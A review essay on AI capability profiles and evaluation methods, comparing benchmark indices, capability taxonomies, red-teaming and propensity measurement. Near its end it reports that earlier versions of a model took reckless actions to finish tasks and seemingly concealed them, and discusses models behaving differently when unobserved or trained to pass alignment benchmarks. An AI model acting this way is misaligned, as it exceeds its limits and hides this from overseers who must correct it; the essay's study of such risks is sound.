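### Would a single index have done as well?

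A buyer hardly needs a profile if one model is best at everything. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same top three in the same order. Epoch AI's model pages list scores of 156 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 152 for Gemini 3 Flash and 145 for o4-mini. Even the share of items passed, the kind of score the authors want to replace, produces this order.

The choice of models made such agreement likely. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. The six models in the study date from July 2024 to February 2026. Profiles should matter more to a buyer choosing between models of similar age and overall score.

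The profile mainly helps explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first for every activity. It leads on only three of the eight capabilities (planning, language and social cognition) and has the lowest estimate of the six systems for episodic memory. It still ranks first because two of the five capabilities workers wanted most, planning and procedural memory, belong to the merged planning group, where its lead is largest. The same profiles would put GPT-5 nano first for an activity that depended mainly on episodic memory.

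The weaker models rank differently in the study's profiles than on the index. An older table from Epoch AI lists GPT-4o mini at 126 and both GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash at about 139. In the study, GPT-4o mini has a higher mean level than either, and it is the best of the four weaker models at building rapport. If this is right, a company could use a small, old model for work that seems beyond it based on its index score.

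The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash look odd. Its semantic memory level is 2.95, while no other model's is below 5.73. It also passed fewer items than GPT-4o mini. The authors mention the low semantic memory level but do not explain it. A fault in collecting or marking the answers could produce these results as easily as a real weakness could.

### How far to trust the scores

Workers said how much planning matters to an activity, not how difficult the planning is, so a suitability score doesn't measure a model's chance of success. Someone who schedules one team's week and someone who schedules a whole factory might both give planning 30 points. A model would then get the same credit for planning in both jobs, even if it could do only the first. Prunty and colleagues accept this limitation and offer the scores as a way of choosing what to pilot.

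The ranking of activities is less reliable than the ranking of models. If the semantic memory rubric rated every model one level too high, all the models' scores on a given activity would rise by the same amount, leaving their order unchanged. But scores would rise more on activities where semantic memory has more weight, which could change the order of the activities.

Coding ranks only 11th in that order, below listening and building rapport, even though Epoch AI lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software. Only about 20 workers supplied the weights for coding. The authors also use coding to illustrate a deeper problem, which is that a task may require different capabilities from an AI system than from a person. Human programmers rely heavily on planning and procedural memory, whereas AI systems often succeed through statistical pattern matching.

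Workers are also likely to overlook abilities they take for granted. They rarely chose object permanence, spatial reasoning or metacognition, and the authors suspect that people use these without noticing. This fits awkwardly with the study's premise that employers can't assume a machine has such basic abilities. Object permanence was the models' weakest capability on average, but it counts for little in the scores.

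The authors also rank activities as targets for deployment by multiplying suitability by importance, and put researching, admin and analysing data at the top. The published numbers do not match this method. The authors define importance as an average over all respondents, which is 2.04 for problem solving and 0.29 for listening. But the published priority scores imply importance values of about 3.1 for problem solving and 2.9 for listening, which look like averages over only the respondents who chose each activity. Using the stated definition, problem solving would rise from 11th place to near the top, and listening would fall from fifth to near the bottom.

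Nearly all the tests use only text, and the models had none of the tools that companies usually give them. An agent with external memory and planning software may not share the weaknesses of the model inside it. For example, a program that tracks what is happening in the background effectively gives the agent object permanence.

Newer models have also quickly overtaken those in the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the study's winner, ranked third of 161 on Epoch AI's index when Google released it in February 2026, and has since fallen to 38th of 240. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems complete freelance projects, Epoch's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists a score of 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's predecessor and 41% for the best system.

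### Which capabilities belong on the list?

Researchers do not agree on a list of abilities. Hernández-Orallo proposed 14 in a 2021 chapter for the OECD. The OECD's indicators, which it calls a beta version, cover nine domains: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory (including learning), vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Experts describe five levels for each domain and judge which one current AI has reached, rather than inferring it from results on individual items.

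The choice of capability list can change the conclusions about jobs. Prunty and colleagues measure social cognition with written questions about beliefs and feelings. Models do well on these, which is partly why communicating, listening and building rapport are among the five activities that suit AI best. The OECD rates ChatGPT-4o at level 2 of 5 on its social interaction scale, which also covers having a body, remembering people over time and having a stable identity. In 2026 the OECD matched its domains to occupations. According to *The OECD AI exposure measure*, AI is closest to routine information processing and administrative work, and occupations that require interpersonal understanding are among those it is furthest from. A manager would reach the same conclusion about administrative work from either approach, but opposite conclusions about work that involves dealing with people.

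*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, lists ten faculties. Eight are basic (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions), and two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Learning has no counterpart among the 18 capabilities in the August study, and attention is one of the two that its researchers dropped. Burnell and his co-authors doubt that existing benchmarks are good enough for profiling AI systems across these faculties. They see large gaps in the coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and a risk of contamination in public tests.

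Burnell and colleagues propose new, unpublished tasks and would also give them to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system's result on each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. Percentiles would provide the common scale that the rubric levels lack, but they would require testing many people on every task. Burnell and colleagues would also test whole systems, including their built-in tools, and they insist that a company still has to try a system on the actual work before deploying it.

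## What can capability profiles add to safety assessment?

An employer choosing a system for office work mainly wants to know what it usually gets right, while someone deciding whether a system is safe to release must also consider the rare cases in which it does serious harm. Researchers tend to approach these problems separately but often use the same words for both. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, the survey that Tešić co-led, Burden and colleagues give the example of a "capability evaluation", which helps a developer or regulator decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and helps a company buying AI find out whether the system can automate a task.

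### Six approaches to evaluation

Tešić and his co-authors collected more than 125 papers, most of them recent, and labelled each by its goals, methods and research culture. The labels for goals included what the evaluators measured, such as performance, safety or cost, and whether they reported an average, an extreme case, or how results vary with features of the task. The main distinction in methods was between reporting observed results and inferring something hidden behind them. Culture covered who did the evaluating, why, and in which discipline. Papers with similar labels formed clusters, and the survey describes six approaches.

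| Approach | Papers | What it typically involves |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 | Comparing systems by their average results on standard items |
| Exploratory | 18 | Testing a hypothesis about how a system reaches its answers |
| Construct-oriented | 15 | Inferring hidden capabilities or traits from results |
| Evals | 13 | Searching for unsafe behaviour, often by provoking it |
| TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) | 10 | Seeking guarantees of safe or reliable behaviour |
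| Real-world impact | 4 | Measuring what happens when people use a system |

A few papers count towards more than one approach. The authors chose papers partly for variety, so the numbers are only a rough guide to the size of each school.

Tešić's work on capability profiles belongs to the construct-oriented school, whose researchers, many of them from cognitive science, try to understand a system by modelling how its success changes with the demands of a task. People who run evals want assurance that a system is safe, so they look for its worst behaviour. They usually do this by red-teaming, in which people or automated agents try to provoke the system into doing something harmful. Each school partly makes up for the other's weakness. Evals find concrete faults that a developer can fix, but failing to find any does not show that the system is safe. Construct-oriented results should carry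 over better to new situations, but they take a lot of expertise to produce and rely on theories of human psychology that may not fit machines.

Developers of leading models already combine benchmarks with evals. Other combinations are uncommon, which the authors see as a missed opportunity. They also say that there is too little work on social and ethical risks in actual use, and that language models lack provable guarantees.

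The confusion over terms extends to the law, where the EU AI Act uses evaluation for two purposes. The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that evaluation shows to have "high impact capabilities". One of those duties is to evaluate the model to find and reduce systemic risks. A good measurement of capabilities could establish whether a model has high impact capabilities without identifying the systemic risks it poses.

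### Burden's argument for measuring capabilities

The survey does not recommend any one approach. In a separate 2024 paper, which he wrote alone, Burden argues that safety requires capability-oriented evaluation. He starts from the premise that anyone who declares a system fit for use is predicting how it will handle tasks it has not yet encountered. General-purpose systems face tasks in endless combinations, and the number of tests needed to cover them grows exponentially with the number of ways the tasks can vary, so testers will never cover them all.

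An average score is a poor basis for predicting how a system will perform in use because it depends on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose a system passes 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. On a test that is nine-tenths easy, it scores 83%. If half of its tasks in actual use are hard, it will succeed only 55% of the time, although the system hasn't changed. An estimate of the level of difficulty it can handle should be the same in both settings, and evaluators who also know how demanding the new tasks are can use it to predict the drop.

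Burden thinks the usual search for "dangerous capabilities" is a mistake. He argues that writing malware is an application of general programming capabilities, which can equally be used to defend a computer network. If he is right, strong programming capabilities are a warning sign even when nobody has tested whether the system can write malware. The term "dangerous capabilities" also draws attention away from harm caused by too little capability, as when a medical system gives inadequate care.

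He compares red-teaming followed by retraining to a game of whack-a-mole. Retraining removes the fault the testers found but has unknown effects on everything else, so the testers have to start again with what is effectively a new system.

Much of this argument depends on whether evaluators have identified what makes tasks hard. An estimate will not hold for a new mix of tasks if those tasks are difficult in ways nobody rated. The ADeLe predictions for unfamiliar benchmarks are the best evidence so far that evaluators can identify these difficulties, but they concern correct answers, not harm. Burden lists predicting dangerous behaviour as future work.

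### Failures that people can plan for

In the August 2026 report, Prunty and colleagues, including Tešić, argue that a system with predictable failures can be a better choice than a more accurate but erratic one.

Imagine two systems that each handle 1,000 tasks a week. The first fails 100 of them, all among the 150 that need long-term planning. The second fails only 40, but its failures follow no pattern. If staff take over the 150 planning tasks, the first system makes no errors on the other 850. With the second, they must check all 1,000 results or accept 40 errors without knowing where they are.

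This argument is sound for ordinary work, as long as somebody acts on the prediction. It is weaker for safety more broadly, because an organisation can only hand over a task if it recognises the danger before the system acts. The example is also much too simple, because real profiles give probabilities of success, and even a high probability leaves some failures that nobody expects.

### Rare failures

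A capability profile does not rule out rare failures. Under the success formula in the August study, with $\alpha$ at 0, a system two levels above an item's only demand still has a 12% chance of failing it. To reduce that chance to one in 10,000, the system would have to be more than nine levels above the demand, but the scale's ratings stop at five. Testers would also see hardly any failures that rare, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

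Rare failures may also have causes that no list of capabilities includes, like the bright green colour that triggered one simulated agent's failures in the earlier experiment. A malicious user will look for such triggers rather than submit typical tasks, so red-teaming suits this problem better than any estimate of typical performance.

A model can behave well on average and still pose a high risk. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the safety report that comes with a model), Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far on essentially every measure, but judged that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. Earlier versions of the model had, on rare occasions, taken reckless measures to complete a difficult task, and in some cases had seemingly concealed doing so. Anthropic compares the model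 to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. A stronger model can do more damage when it goes wrong, and people give it harder work with less supervision.

Capabilities matter even to someone who cares only about the worst case. A capability profile can help estimate how much damage a failure might do and identify which tasks to test most aggressively, although it is poor evidence of how often the worst failures will happen.

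### Tests that are too easy

To limit how much damage a system could do, evaluators need an upper bound on its capabilities, and a test can provide one only if the system fails some of the items. Suppose a system passes 100 items, each of which demands a single capability at level 4. By the same formula, a system at level 6 would have about a three in a million chance of doing this, so the system is almost certainly above level 6. But the probability is 0.78 at level 10 and 0.97 at level 12, so evaluators could hardly distinguish between those two levels.

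Tests of hacking ability became too easy for leading models in 2026. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a public security benchmark, and Mythos Preview solved each of them in all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench no longer provides enough information about leading models. Most benchmarks in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were also too easy for the model, so its score had a wide margin of error. Outside Anthropic, the security entrepreneur David Slater's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*.

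According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some observers thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, partly because they relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference between them. Some of the results also came from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Once harder benchmarks appeared, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in benchmark scores and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, although the margins of error overlap.

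A capability profile would have had the same ceiling. The battery in the August study has no items at the top demand level, so it could not set an upper limit on a very strong system's capabilities either. But its ratings show the highest demand level the items cover, which a percentage score does not.

Epoch AI's analysis also shows why it helps to measure capabilities separately. Epoch AI found a clear advance in exploiting known software vulnerabilities, but could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding new ones. Companies reported many more vulnerabilities after its release, but they had also begun spending much more on looking for them, and no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities was still hard enough to measure the improvement. A single "cyber" score would combine the two skills, though they call for different precautions. These practical skills are, however, much narrower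 than the planning or language in Tešić's profiles.

Even a test with very hard items may underestimate a capability if the system is poorly prompted or does not try.

### What a system tends to do

Burden concedes that evaluators cannot infer from a capability how likely a system is to use it. Most adults, for example, could seriously hurt someone but never do. He wants evaluators to find the circumstances and incentives that predictably lead to dangerous behaviour.

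His colleagues have replied by proposing to measure propensities as well, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it is able to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main proposal. Prunty, Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo co-wrote it, but Tešić did not.

The usual formulas assume that more is always better, so they do not suit propensities. Refusing requests is one case where that assumption fails. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected results from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (the correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77). A single "safety ability" explained only 47% of the differences between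 models, whereas three factors, which the paper calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a band of suitable levels, from $b_l$ to $b_u$, in place of a single difficulty. A system with propensity $\theta$ succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

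The first $\sigma$ term falls towards zero when the system has too little of the propensity, and the second when it has too much. The slope $a$ is steeper for narrow bands, and $A$ scales the result so that the chance of success is 1 in the middle of the band. If no amount of the propensity is too much, the second term disappears and the ordinary capability formula remains.

In their example, a system chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15). A reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500, and a very cautious one takes the certain $10. On a scale of risk aversion from −3 to +3, they put the band for this item at −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, the chance of success is 1 for a system at −1, about 0.54 at either end of the band, and about 0.17 at 2.

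They tried the method on 12 language models and four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering when one doesn't know. The roughly 250 questions for each propensity were easy, so that wrong answers would reflect a tendency and not a lack of ability. They instructed each model to lean one way or the other, to seven degrees. In most cases the measured propensity followed the instructions closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. Without any instructions, Llama 3.2 had a risk aversion of −2.79, close to the reckless end of the scale.

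Adding propensity ratings to the 18 ADeLe demand ratings improved prediction only slightly. On benchmarks the predictor had not seen, AUROC rose by an average of 0.019, with improvements for 10 of the 12 models. There was no significant gain on familiar benchmarks. The predictors used ratings of the items, not the propensities measured in the first experiment, so they do little to confirm those measurements. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, which is plausible because an exam question gives a model little opportunity to show a tendency. But they measured success on questions, and a preference for red over blue is very different from a willingness to deceive.

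*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up also written without Tešić, comes closer to safety by extending the list to 28 propensities, including need for power and Machiavellianism. It cites the EU's code of practice for AI developers as one reason to measure propensities. One language model wrote 8,376 test items, many set in high-risk fields such as finance and cybersecurity, and another rated the suitable band for each without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This comparison checks only the ratings, and the paper does not estimate any system's propensities.

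Multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of how a system will act when it believes nobody is watching. Burden compares this to people behaving differently when observed, and doubts that any purely behavioural test could rule out pretence in a very advanced system. He has some hope for methods that examine a network's inner workings. Two years later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers still have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to score well on them. The new propensity battery has the same problem, because Romero and colleagues have published its items and developers could train on them, deliberately or not.
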